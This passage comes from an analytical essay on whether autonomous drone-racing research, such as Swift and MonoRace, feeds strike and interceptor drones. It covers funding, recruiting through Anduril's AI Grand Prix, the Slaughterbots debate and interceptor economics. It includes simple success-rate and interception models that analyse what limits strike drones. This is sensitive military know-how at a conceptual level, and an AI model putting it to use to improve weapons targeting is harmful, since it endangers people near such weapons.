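The similarity probably has more to do with navigation than with speed. Lappin writes that Lanius uses camera images and simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). A drone with SLAM maps unfamiliar surroundings while working out its own position on that map. Roboticists were working on SLAM in the 1990s, long before anyone raced an autonomous drone. Scaramuzza's team flew a camera drone without satellite navigation in 2009, so it makes sense that he recognised the approach.

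Lanius has less in common with the laboratory's fast drones because it builds its map in flight. Swift had its map before the race. The forest drone of 2021 flew without one and was meant to replace the conventional approach of mapping in flight.

The dates also make it unlikely that Lanius drew directly on the racing work. Elbit unveiled Lanius in November 2022, nine months before *Nature* published the Swift paper. The forest paper appeared about a year before Lanius, so Elbit could have used it, but a year is a short time to turn a new research result into a product.

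Elbit and the Zurich laboratory may also have arrived at similar methods because they faced the same limits. Satellite signals are unreliable indoors, and a drone of this size can't carry much more than a camera, an IMU and a small computer. Elbit's engineers may well have read the Zurich papers too, since most are free to read, and Scaramuzza accepts that publications create an indirect connection. A shared piece of code or a statement from an Elbit engineer could settle the question, but neither has come to light.

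In civil work, methods do spread through publications. MonoRace's direct control of the motors came from research on landing spacecraft. *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* (Troha, 2026) describes a team of students and a graduate from Georgia Tech who built racing software by combining existing research and approaches from earlier competitions with their own ideas. They started in June 2026, at first working only at weekends, and came seventh out of about 3,000 teams in the online qualifying rounds.

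If students can do that in their spare time, an arms company with full-time engineers can too. But the team avoided reinforcement learning, the method behind Swift and MonoRace, because it expected older control methods to work more safely on a real drone. So even a good racing team may have little use for the newest racing research, and the same could be true of a weapons manufacturer.

### Money from DARPA and Lockheed Martin

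Funding links racing research to the military more directly, but the money goes to the laboratory. Scaramuzza worked on a project financed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and took part in a race organised by the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

DARPA's main programme on the subject, Fast Lightweight Autonomy, ran from 2015 to 2018. It aimed to develop software that could fly a small quadrotor through cluttered surroundings at up to 20 metres per second without satellite navigation or a remote pilot. DARPA wanted soldiers and rescue teams to be able to see inside a dangerous building before entering. Elbit's Lanius also scouts buildings, but there is no evidence that Elbit received anything from the programme.

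Scaramuzza describes his DARPA project as purely basic research. He says the American military received no software and learned of the results only shortly before publication. If so, DARPA had no lasting advantage over anyone else who read the paper. It may still have got what it wanted, because funding research on fast flight without satellite navigation is likely to attract more researchers to the problem, and DARPA can use whatever they publish.

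The Lockheed Martin race was AlphaPilot, which the company ran with the Drone Racing League in 2019. TU Delft's team won the first prize of $1 million and Scaramuzza's came second. He says his team gave the company no code. In 2020 the team published a description of its system that anyone could read, including Lockheed Martin's engineers.

Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, paid a large prize to TU Delft, whose drone beat three world champions six years later. TU Delft had been racing autonomous drones before AlphaPilot and continued long after it, so the prize should not be credited with that success. The prize also does not show that racing software went into a Lockheed Martin weapon. The company would have had to receive the teams' work and then use it, and Scaramuzza says his team handed over nothing.

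### People and the AI Grand Prix

An engineer who changes jobs takes along knowledge that never appeared in a paper, such as which ideas failed. Scaramuzza acknowledges that his staff take their know-how with them when they leave, including when they move to an arms company. The examples in Swissinfo's article are civil, though. A colleague went to NASA, and the laboratory's first start-up, which Facebook bought in 2016, went on to develop the Oculus Quest virtual-reality headset.

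The founders of Neros went from racing drones to making weapons. Both skipped much of school to race, and neither went to university. At a military test in Alaska in 2025, Monroe-Anderson, one of the founders, flew a drone through jamming that failed to bring it down. The Star credits their racing background with giving them an edge in speed, agility and design. But racing drones are hard to fly, and armies want weapons that soldiers can use with little training. Neros usually trains troops for five days.

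But their expertise was in building and piloting drones, not in the software that replaces a pilot. Anduril, a much larger American defence company, has since organised a race for people who write such software. When someone suggested that Anduril sponsor an ordinary drone race, its founder, Palmer Luckey, called this "a really dumb thing for Anduril to sponsor", according to DroneXL (2026). He wanted a race about "how well programmers and engineers can make a drone fly itself", because Anduril's business depends on drones that don't need constant human control. According to DroneXL, Anduril created the AI Grand Prix because no such event existed. However, autonomous drones had been racing each other since 2016.

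In the first season, in 2026, about 3,000 teams competed online in a simulator, and the best 15 went on to fly real drones in California in September. Neros, which had started with racing parts, built the drones. Each team got four identical quadrotors with eight-inch propellers and could not modify them. A team that wrecked all four was out. Brejlová reports that the Czech team Remānguys had two left after the semi-final.

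The organisers will divide $500,000 in prize money among the best teams and guarantee each of the top ten at least $5,000, although Semafor's *Anduril launches new drone racing competition* (2026) describes the full sum as the top prize. One person from the winning team can also "win a job" at Anduril, which according to *Forget a degree* (Fore, 2026) means skipping the company's usual recruiting process and going straight to interviews with hiring managers.

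Under the AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules*, the winner must be at least 18 to take the job and may need an American security clearance. Someone who is not a "U.S. Person" is eligible only if Anduril has a business-critical vacancy in that person's country of citizenship. If nobody on the winning team can or wants to take the job, each member gets an extra $10,000.

Russian citizens may not compete or watch, a ban the organisers attribute to American security and trade restrictions. The rules don't exclude Chinese citizens from racing, but Semafor reports that a winner from China could not have the job, for national security reasons.

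Under the competition's rules, entrants keep ownership of their software, and the organisers may use it only to run, monitor and judge the competition. The organisers' access ends with the season, and they may not copy the software into systems that the competition doesn't need. These limits also apply to Neros, a founding partner. If the organisers keep to them, no entrant's software will go into a weapon through the contest unless its owner separately agrees.

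No such limit applies to contacting the people who wrote the code. By taking part, they "irrevocably consent" to contact from recruiters at the sponsor and its affiliates. With 3,000 teams of one to eight people, this covers between 3,000 and 24,000 programmers. The AI Grand Prix website adds that Anduril will screen the best university entrants in California for internships and entry-level jobs. The winner's single job is therefore a small part of the recruiting.

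This arrangement probably suits Anduril. Software that flies a drone through square gates in a warehouse is of limited use to a weapons company, but the people who wrote it can write other software. The company can also watch candidates get their programs working on real drones within a few days, which is more informative than a CV.

The recruiting extends to people too young to hire. Minors can enter with their parents' consent, and Anduril promises to look for legal "externship opportunities" for minors on the winning team if their families are interested. One founder's 16-year-old son is a pilot and programmer for Remānguys.

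Some entrants were interested in military drones before they entered. The founders of Remānguys used to work on streaming video games over long distances, where they found that the delay had to stay below 30 milliseconds. They thought drone pilots at the front had the same problem, and that streaming could let those pilots work from thousands of kilometres away. They then decided that removing the pilot would be even better. Founders like these can apply their racing experience to military work without changing employers.

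The Drone Champions League, which runs the race, scheduled the final for November in Columbus, Ohio, the state where Anduril is building a very large factory. By mid-November the final had not taken place, and Brejlová expected it within a month. So far the AI Grand Prix shows that a weapons company is using autonomous racing to look for staff, but not that it has hired anyone this way.

### Documented and inferred routes

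| Route | Documented | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Racing drones and their parts became strike drones | A contribution from autonomous racing research |
| Code | Hobby software flies strike drones; Neros is adopting open standards | Laboratory code for racing or forest flight in a weapon |
| Methods | The Zurich laboratory and Elbit use similar algorithms, by Scaramuzza's account | Elbit took its methods from Zurich |
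| Money | DARPA and Lockheed Martin paid for research and prizes | The payments led to a particular weapon |
| People | Racers founded Neros; Anduril recruits at a race | Researchers took racing autonomy into a weapons project |

All the documented transfers into weapons come from the sport or from open-source projects, while links between autonomous racing research and particular weapons are inferred. This may be partly because anyone can recognise a racing frame in a photograph of a strike drone, but outsiders can find little trace of an engineer reading a paper or changing jobs. Published methods and people are therefore the most likely routes for racing autonomy to reach weapons, even though the evidence for hardware transfers is much stronger.

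## Does racing research make strike drones more dangerous?

Racing autonomy matters here only if weapons makers gain something useful from it, whatever route it might take into weapons. Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, think weapons makers would. They call MonoRace's win in Abu Dhabi an overlooked "AlphaGo moment", after the program that beat human champions at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, and expect it to affect battlefields around the world.

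Beating champions shows that a machine is good at racing. To conclude that racing research makes weapons more dangerous, and does more harm than good, one needs at least four premises:

1. Racing research improves abilities that strike drones lack.
2. Those abilities limit strike drones now, more than target recognition, jamming, payload or supply do.
3. Open research brings the abilities sooner, or to more people, than closed military work would.
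4. The added harm outweighs the civil gains.

If the first three are true, open racing research is already making strike drones more dangerous. The fourth is needed only to conclude that researchers should stop or keep their results secret.

### What racing could add

Good pilots are scarce. FPV pilots in Ukraine needed about a month of training and many failed the course, according to a 2023 article about Swift quoted on the blog Isegoria. A trained policy takes seconds to copy, and every copy flies equally well. Scaramuzza said in the same article that Swift was more consistent and precise than people and flew paths the human champions had not thought possible.

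Racing teams also have to fit all their software on a small, light computer. According to The Blaze's *The drone racing world just had its John Henry moment*, Christophe De Wagter, who led the TU Delft team, said after the win in Abu Dhabi that computing power and energy limit AI in robots, and that racing is an ideal test case for efficient AI. He was hoping for civil uses, but a cheap strike drone also has to run on a small computer and battery. *On Your Own*, the paper from the Abu Dhabi team TII, lists defence, farming and logistics among the industries where drones are spreading, and names vision-based autonomy as one of the technologies that make this possible.

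One objection is that racing software can do very little except race. Scaramuzza said Swift "only works for drone racing and for a specific racing track", and a battlefield has no gates that the drone could use to correct its estimate of its position.

Researchers have since removed some of these limits. Drones now fly through forests without a map, and Green and colleagues trained a policy that can fly courses it has never seen. But the forest drones didn't learn to fly by racing, and Green's policy still received the positions of the next gates. So the first premise is true of research on agile flight as a whole, but only partly true of racing. Racing has mostly contributed components, such as small networks that control motors directly, methods for estimating position from a single camera, and training methods that work on a real drone. A weapons engineer could use any of these outside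 racing.

### What limits strike drones now

An attack can fail at several stages, and a simple model shows what it means for one of them to "limit" the weapon:

$$S = p_{\text{link}} \times p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{fly}} \times p_{\text{damage}}$$

S is the share of drones that succeed. The other terms are the shares that get through each stage, out of those that reached it. The stages are keeping the radio link, finding a target, flying the approach and doing enough damage. With invented values of 40, 70, 80 and 80 percent, S is 18 percent, which is within the range that Ukrainian interviewees reported for strikes without autonomous navigation.

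| Improvement | Success rate | Compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1.0 times |
| Perfect flying | 22% | 1.25 times |
| Perfect target finding | 26% | 1.4 times |
| Perfect link | 45% | 2.5 times |
| Perfect flying, and no link needed | 56% | 3.1 times |

Improving a stage with success rate p can multiply the overall success rate by at most 1/p, so the stage with the lowest rate has the most room for improvement. The last row best supports the second premise. An onboard policy would fly better than most pilots and make the link unnecessary, so it would improve both stages. The article that Isegoria quotes predicted that a "super-skilled AI" would push success rates far above 70 percent and end the risk of jamming.

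Front-line operators' estimates imply that a highly skilled pilot makes a drone two to five times as effective, but a racing policy would replace only the pilot's flying skill. It can't find targets, recognise decoys or choose a route that keeps the signal.

Armies also have cheaper ways to deal with jamming, such as fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance. If terminal guidance really succeeds 70 to 80 percent of the time, perfect flying could raise the hit rate by a factor of 1.4 at most. If the true rate is 40 percent, it could raise it by a factor of up to 2.5. The second premise therefore depends partly on hit rates that nobody has measured properly.

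Carrying an explosive also makes a drone less agile. If MonoRace's drone carried a load equal to its own weight, its thrust-to-weight ratio would halve, and the radius of its tightest level turn at top speed would double to about 24 metres. No control policy can restore that agility, because the drone's motors limit its thrust.

Agile flight does, however, have advantages that hit rates don't measure. A drone that turns hard is more difficult to shoot down, as The Blaze's article says of MonoRace's technology, and one that can avoid obstacles can reach places that others can't. For most attacks, though, the missing ability seems to be judgement about targets. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that armies still need people to tell friend from enemy and to deal with camouflage and decoys. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian report from September,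 concludes that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

### Two imaginary drones

A drone with a perfect racing policy but no ability to recognise targets would fly as fast as its motors allow and never crash, but someone would have to tell it where to go. It could hit a building or a parked aircraft at a known position, as older and larger weapons already can. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers about 110 metres in ten seconds, so a position that old would be of little use.

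A drone that flew at only 18 km/h could not keep up with a truck, and soldiers would have time to shoot at it, even if it recognised every target perfectly and could tell soldiers from civilians. It could still attack stationary targets, or wait for a moving target to come close, as a loitering munition does.

Neither drone needs a radio link, so their success rates in the model above differ in only two terms. Which drone succeeds more often depends on whether the fast one finds a target more often than the slow one reaches it. Both do well against fixed targets at known positions, though the fast drone probably does better. The fast drone finds almost no targets that move or hide, while the slow one has a chance against them.

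The slow drone is also easier to fix because it needs speed, which ordinary strike drones already have. It would close a one-kilometre gap to the truck in three minutes at 60 km/h and in one minute at 100 km/h. The fast drone is harder to fix because it lacks the ability that armies are still struggling to automate.

This counts against the second premise for now, but recognition is improving, and better recognition makes flying skill more valuable. The Russian drone that failed to get round a building in Zaporizhzhia was limited by its flying ability, although it needed ordinary obstacle avoidance rather than racing techniques.

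The answer also depends on who is attacking. An army has to avoid hitting its own soldiers, and may want to spare civilians. Choussat points out that an attacker who is willing to kill anyone doesn't have to make these distinctions. For that attacker, finding a way through a city may matter more than recognizing targets, so research on flight among obstacles could add more to the danger.

### Three years, ten years or decades

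The article in The Strategist that questioned the hit rates of guided drones also forecasts that reliable autonomy, able to attack targets on "a simple battlefield", will not be ready for large-scale adoption until 2026 to 2028 at the earliest. Its author reaches this date by comparing autonomous racing with manual FPV flight, which he says took about a decade to go from breakthrough research, around 2012, to widespread military use in 2022. He treats the 2023 Swift paper as the equivalent breakthrough for autonomous racing.

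A ten-year lag from 2023, however, would end in 2033, not 2026. The earlier dates fit a shorter lag that the article also mentions. Betaflight, open-source flight-control software used in racing, reached commercial users within three to four years of the research peak. The author calls his window of three to five years the best case, so his forecast gives the earliest dates to expect. The military precedent would suggest a date several years later.

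That precedent may be misleading, because it is a single case and the decade ended when Russia invaded Ukraine. The article describes the science as settled long before then. The missing condition was a large war in which soldiers needed cheap precision weapons, and that condition already exists for engineers now working on autonomy. But Swift contributed nothing to solving target recognition, so its publication may be the wrong date to count from.

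According to the same article, the Zurich team's lead researcher has written that the wait is more likely to be decades, because no battlefield is as simple and predictable as his laboratory. The article doesn't name him, but he may be Scaramuzza, who heads the laboratory. In November 2021, Scaramuzza signed an appeal whose signatories, Swissinfo reports, expected unregulated lethal autonomous weapons to become a reality within a decade. Both views can be right, since an army can use a weapon long before it works reliably.

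In January 2023 Scaramuzza told Swissinfo that AI-guided drones were still too inaccurate for war. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy such drones. By August 2026 a large share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock, and Russia had probably killed civilians with a drone that picked its own target. In October LB.ua reported that the use of AI-guided drones was growing and warned that jamming could stop working.

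Even so, people still do most of the flying and choose most of the targets. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Fedorov, the former defence minister, credits drones with more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Human pilots flew most of those drones for most of the flight.

"Decades" was too long an estimate for autonomous weapons in the strict sense, which probably arrived within five years of the letter. It could still be right for a drone that chooses targets as reliably as a good soldier in any surroundings. The Strategist's forecast has not been proved wrong, but it has barely been tested. Its window opened only this year, and because it gave only an earliest date, a later arrival would not disprove it. The arrival of crude autonomy in 2026 doesn't confirm the reasoning behind the forecast either, because the Molniya and the V2U did not need champion-level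 flight, and there is no evidence that racing research helped their developers.

An army may not wait for reliable drones anyway. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that a small autonomous weapon need only be 90 percent reliable, and that even 50 percent would be fine. He thought people who expected such weapons to take decades were either ignorant or insincere. An army can afford many failures at a few hundred dollars a drone, but a drone that picks the wrong target endangers the people near it.

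### Who needs open research

Closed military work would produce agile autonomous drones sooner or later, so the third premise is about timing and access. On access, a World Economic Forum article (2022) argued that commercial drones could already fly through dense obstacles and follow a particular person, and that once someone adapted the software to kill, nothing practical could stop the code from spreading. The National Interest's *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI* argues that reckless and malicious people can get potentially lethal algorithms far too easily. It retells a reporter's meeting in a park near Kyiv with a group of young men who had started a drone company. The chief executive rode off on a motorcycle, and one of the company's drones chased him by itself.

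Scaramuzza gave a reason to doubt that arms companies depend on university work. When Lockheed Martin sponsored AlphaPilot in 2019, he told the University of Zurich that his laboratory published its results as a matter of principle but disclosed its source code only to a limited extent. Lockheed Martin would have had to license the code, and he didn't expect the company to do so because it had many more people than he did. A company that large can probably reproduce a published method, and might have developed it independently.

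Smaller developers, like the Georgia Tech students in the AI Grand Prix, have more to gain from open papers, but open research doesn't supply everything a weapon needs. The Strategist's article names data, rather than hardware, as the barrier to full autonomy. This seems right for recognition, which requires pictures of real targets in smoke, under trees and behind camouflage. It is less convincing for flight, because Zhang's team trained its forest drone on simple simulated shapes, and other engineers could do much the same. Racing laboratories therefore publish methods for flight, which takes little battlefield data, while the armies that are fighting keep the target pictures needed for recognition.

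Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the worldwide spread of autonomous weapons inevitable and restrictions on AI hardware and software futile. If they are right, the third premise is weaker than it looks, because research can be blamed only for giving people something earlier than they would otherwise have got it. Nobody knows how much earlier. It may be months for a large army at war, which can pay its own engineers, but it could be many years for a small group that could never do the research itself.

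### "Slaughterbots" and small groups

The best-known warning about small groups is *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film that Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, released in November 2017. Diplomats at an arms meeting in Geneva saw it that month. In the film, a company presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill, and unknown people then use them against politicians and students. Russell wanted to show that such weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch any number of them.

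Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that December. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which introduces his article, calls the film good propaganda and "very much science fiction". Scharre didn't dispute that the technology existed, but he objected to four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments couldn't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". But he believed that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that the technology was "already too ubiquitous to stop".

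In January 2018, Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied that they still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and that expecting more security from an unregulated arms race was wishful thinking. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) then pointed to two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on a tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more frequent, larger and more autonomous attacks, and eventually swarms, but not mass destruction. He added that people who agree on what is technically possible can still disagree about how institutions will react to it.

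Nine years after the film, both sides have been right about some things.

| Prediction | Who made it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that choose targets need no research breakthrough | Russell | Probably right |
| A wartime crash project could produce the film's drones in under two years | Russell | Untested, but looks optimistic |
| Small groups will prefer human pilots | Russell | Right so far |
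| Tens of thousands of drones will need autonomy | Russell | Wrong for a long war, untested for one attack |
| Defences against small drones exist | Scharre | Right, but many drones get through |
| Non-state groups will launch more and larger attacks | Scharre | Right |
| Their drones will become more autonomous and form swarms | Scharre | Little public evidence |
| They will not reach the scale of mass destruction | Scharre | Right so far |

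Russell told Crowder that anyone making a few dozen drones might as well pilot them, and would need autonomy only for tens of thousands. That prediction failed. Ukraine now builds more than 20,000 FPV drones on an average day, by Firsov's estimate, and people still fly most of them. They can because each pilot uses up one drone after another. To launch tens of thousands at once, an attacker would still need either as many pilots or software to replace them.

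Russell also told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasures. Scharre thought something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones, and Ukraine has since hung nets over miles of road. Choussat reports that about three-quarters of drones of some types never reach their targets. But small drones cause most of the casualties in the war, so these defences are less reassuring than Scharre made them sound.

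Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that no agency could find everyone making small numbers of drones, but that a treaty could stop companies from openly producing swarms. The World Economic Forum's article also described control of the drones themselves as the only plausible countermeasure. Such control is much harder now than it was in 2019 or 2022, because factories make millions of strike drones each year and hobbyists can buy similar parts.

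Non-state groups have learned to use drones. Yemen's Houthis have repeatedly attacked ships in the Red Sea with them. Escadrone and Black Raven were helping to defend Ukraine, but they also showed how little a small group needs to use drones. Their drones had human pilots, as Russell would have expected.

If Scharre was right that crude autonomous weapons were already within reach of such groups in 2017, years before Swift's first win, then racing research did not make those weapons available. But it could weaken Russell's reassurance about small groups. These groups use pilots because pilots are better than cheap software and few attacks need many drones. Free software that could fly through a city as well as a trained pilot would remove the first reason and make larger attacks easier to organise. No racing or forest drone can do that yet, but several laboratories are working towards parts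 of it for rescue and delivery.

### Harm and civil gains

Suppose weapons makers use a published method with probability q, and publication gives it to them Δt years earlier than they would otherwise have had it. If the method adds harm h in each year of use, the harm that publication adds is roughly

$$H = q \, \Delta t \, h$$

If the chance of use is 50% and the head start is one year, publication is responsible for half a year of the added harm, not for everything the weapon ever does. For large armies, the added harm (h) is high but the head start (Δt) is probably short. Small groups may gain a longer head start, but h is low as long as human pilots work just as well for them. The worrying case is a group that has both a long head start and a reason to attack on a large scale.

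Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons make it politically easier to start a war, because the attacker loses fewer soldiers. They write that this danger grows as the weapons improve, even if civilian casualties fall. Better flight would add to the danger, but so would better recognition, cheaper drones and more of them.

Racing research has civil benefits, but most are still to come. Hanover and colleagues point out that a faster drone covers more ground. A search drone with ten minutes of battery covers three kilometres at five metres per second and six kilometres at ten, if the extra speed doesn't drain the battery much sooner. Scaramuzza made a larger claim to Swissinfo, that the algorithms his team uses to fly drones have also been used in breast cancer screening and have saved millions of people. This is a good argument against banning neural networks, but nobody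 in this debate proposes a ban. It is weak evidence for the value of racing, since doctors would have those algorithms without it.

Stopping the research would also have drawbacks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the military value of AI to lead to censorship of civil research and less cooperation between countries. They would rather regulate explicit weapons research and military data than basic AI research. Racing depends heavily on open exchange; MonoRace, for example, drew on spacecraft research.

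Not everyone considers a better strike drone a harm. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. For Ukraine, a drone that gets through jamming may save a position and the soldiers in it, and fast autonomous flight could also help interceptors. But Russia can use published methods too, so any assessment of the benefit to Ukraine also has to include what Russian drones could do with them.

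These gains and harms can't be measured in the same unit, so no calculation can settle the fourth premise. But the added harm is probably small so far, because flying skill seldom limits a strike drone and there is little evidence that weapons makers needed racing papers. Modest civil gains are enough to outweigh it. That balance could change quickly if target recognition became cheap and reliable, because flying skill would be worth much more to an attacker.

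## Interceptor drones and the defensive value of speed

Bahnam and colleagues hope that flight as fast as MonoRace's will have mainly civil uses, but they expect armies to take an interest in it and say it has "not only offensive but also defensive utility". The most obvious defensive use is in interceptor drones. Flying skill seldom limits a strike drone, but an interceptor has to catch something that may be flying away from it, so fast flight could help the defender more than the attacker.

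### Catching a moving aircraft

A strike drone can reach a parked vehicle at almost any speed. An interceptor that is slower than its target will never catch it from behind, and if it is faster, the chase takes a time

$$t = \frac{D}{v_i - v_t}$$

where D is the target's lead and $v_i$ and $v_t$ are the speeds of the interceptor and the target. Suppose an attack drone flies at 180 km/h and has a lead of five kilometres. An interceptor needs 15 minutes to catch it at 200 km/h, but only three at 280 km/h. MonoRace's drone, with its top speed of 102 km/h, would just fall further behind.

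A jet-powered drone flying at 400 km/h would outrun all three, so an interceptor would have to meet it from the front. If the interceptor flew at 280 km/h, the two would close the last 100 metres in about half a second. Even if it could accelerate sideways at three g, the interceptor could shift its path by only about four metres in that time. With the same sideways acceleration, a strike drone approaching a parked vehicle at 100 km/h has 3.6 seconds for the last 100 metres, enough to correct an error of 190 metres. An interceptor that misses the jet needs about eight seconds to turn round, and by then the jet is 900 metres away and the distance is still growing.

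Gun crews on the ground have the same problem. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut their reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Speed alone would explain that drop only if the drones flew ten times as fast, so the crews presumably also notice some of the faster drones when they are already closer.

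### Merops and its Ukrainian rivals

The best-known Western interceptor is Merops, made by Perennial Autonomy, which also makes the Hornet strike drone. It is a fixed-wing drone about 90 centimetres long that flies at up to 280 km/h and costs roughly $15,000, according to C4ISRNet's *Video shows a Ukrainian unit running down a Russian Shahed* (2026). The Shaheds it intercepts cost $30,000 to $50,000 each.

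Ukrainian forces first used the Merops interceptor drone in June 2024. After drones entered Polish and Romanian airspace in late 2025, the US Army sent Merops to both countries (Hepburn (2026), in *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO's Eastern Flank*). When war with Iran began in February 2026, the Army bought 13,000 of the interceptors in eight days. At $15,000 each, the whole order cost about as much as 65 Patriot missiles like those the Pentagon had been firing at Shaheds. Lithuania bought 48 interceptors in April, and Cozmei (2026), in *Armata anunță că sistemul american anti-dronă Merops a fost integrat*, reported in June that Romania had made Merops part of its air defences. By October it was an American "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Army's plans (Newdick (2026), in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*).

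Ukrainian interceptors are much cheaper. Defense News' *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* (2026) gives a typical price of $1,000 to $3,000 and names four models as the main ones used against Shaheds: P1-SUN, Sting, Octopus and Bullet. The jet-powered Bullet exceeds 300 km/h. In March, a crew of two used Stings, which cost about $2,500 each, to bring down 23 Shaheds in one engagement (Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*). If none of the interceptors missed, the crew used about $57,500 worth of Stings to destroy drones worth at least $690,000.

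Russia launched an average of 222 drones a night in April. Using one Merops, an American interceptor, against each would cost $3.3 million a night, compared with about $440,000 for interceptors priced at $2,000 each. The price of a Merops may fall, since the U.S. Army expects to pay less than $10,000 for each one once production grows.

Some of the cost comparisons are exaggerated. C4ISRNet mentions a cost ratio of up to 85 to 1 in Ukraine's favour, but by its own prices even the most expensive Shahed costs only 50 times as much as the cheapest interceptor. In *Expensive But Effective?* (Lazăr, 2026), an interview about firing air-to-air missiles at cheap drones, Sandu-Valentin Mateiu objects to judging air defence by price at all. His objection is reasonable, because a $30,000 drone can wreck a power station worth thousands of times as much.

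### What the success rates measure

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives one of the few success rates for interceptor drones alone, more than 60 percent of missions, but does not explain how it was calculated. At 60 percent, the cost per drone destroyed would be about $4,200 with a Sting and $25,000 with a Merops, both less than the cost of a Shahed.

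Most of the higher figures describe Ukraine's air defences as a whole, including guns, missiles, aircraft and jammers. The share of Russian drones they stopped rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, 2026). Jet-powered Shaheds, which Russia began launching in large numbers that summer, are harder to stop. At the end of September, the air force reported that it had shot down or jammed a record 84 percent of them (NV, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets, all but 255, and 91 percent of other drones, according to the General Staff (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026).

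Claims for particular products are less consistent. An American general said in November 2025 that Merops accounted for 40 percent of all Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine. In May 2026, Defense News reported more than 1,000 kills since mid-2024, and by July a German company that helps produce Merops claimed more than 4,000. Ukraine says it neutralised more than 4,800 Shaheds in October 2026 alone (Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026)). Merops therefore can't have destroyed 40 percent of all the Shaheds Ukraine has stopped, though the general may have meant a particular period, or only those brought down by interceptor drones.

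Drones made by General Cherry, the manufacturer of the Bullet, reportedly had 11,473 confirmed hits in March 2026. Russia launched a record 6,663 long-range drones in April, so many of the March hits must have been on other targets. Ukraine's battle-management systems check video of kills, which is better evidence than a manufacturer's claim. But a success rate also requires a count of the interceptors that missed, and no independent body has published one.

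### How much of the chase is automatic

The Bullet has a crew of four: a driver, an operator, a navigator and someone to handle communications. According to Defense News, Stanislav Gryshyn, a co-founder of General Cherry, told Military Times that the guidance system predicts where the target will go, the operator confirms the attack through FPV goggles, and the system completes the interception. This is terminal guidance against an airborne target. Having a navigator suggests that people still direct the interceptor to the right part of the sky.

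Merops can fly autonomously or under a remote pilot, and it uses its own sensors to find the target when jammers cut its link, according to Defence Blog's *Eric Schmidt's drone killer is now protecting U.S. troops in Germany*. The Ukrainian Zirka, which has shot down a jet drone, automates more of the chase than the Bullet does. The Zirka's software detects and tracks the target and steers towards it, while the crew mostly manages the closing speed (Zoria, 2026, *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*).

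All three automate the recognition or tracking of another aircraft, which MonoRace can't do.

### Learning to chase and to escape

Academic researchers have begun to train interceptors much like racing drones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained two simulated quadrotors with identical abilities against each other. The pursuer carried a net and earned a reward for catching the evader, and the evader earned one for staying away. Training took about 90 minutes on one computer. The evader learned to dive, stop suddenly and feint, and the pursuer learned to anticipate these moves.

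The team then compared the trained pursuer with two standard methods. One flies straight at the target's current position, and the other uses a version of proportional navigation, a missile-guidance method that steers according to how the direction to the target is changing. The table shows how many targets each pursuer caught within ten seconds in a simulated arena 40 metres across, with 10,000 attempts for each combination.

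| Pursuer | Hovering target | Target with a simple escape rule | Trained evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the target | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Trained pursuer | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

The trained pursuer was the best at catching a trained evader but by far the worst at catching a hovering drone. Its training probably included no stationary targets, so it flew as if every target would flee. Gavin's team didn't test a target flying steadily in a straight line, as a long-range attack drone presumably does for most of its route. The hovering result suggests that older guidance might do better against such a target, and that learned pursuit will help mainly when attack drones start to dodge. Some may already dodge. C4ISRNet cites a Greek report that a Merops test in Romania failed because of "target maneuvering".

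In the real-world test, a quadrotor caught its target seven times in 28 seconds. But the target was simulated, and a motion-capture system supplied the real drone's position. The study did not cover finding a fast target with onboard sensors.

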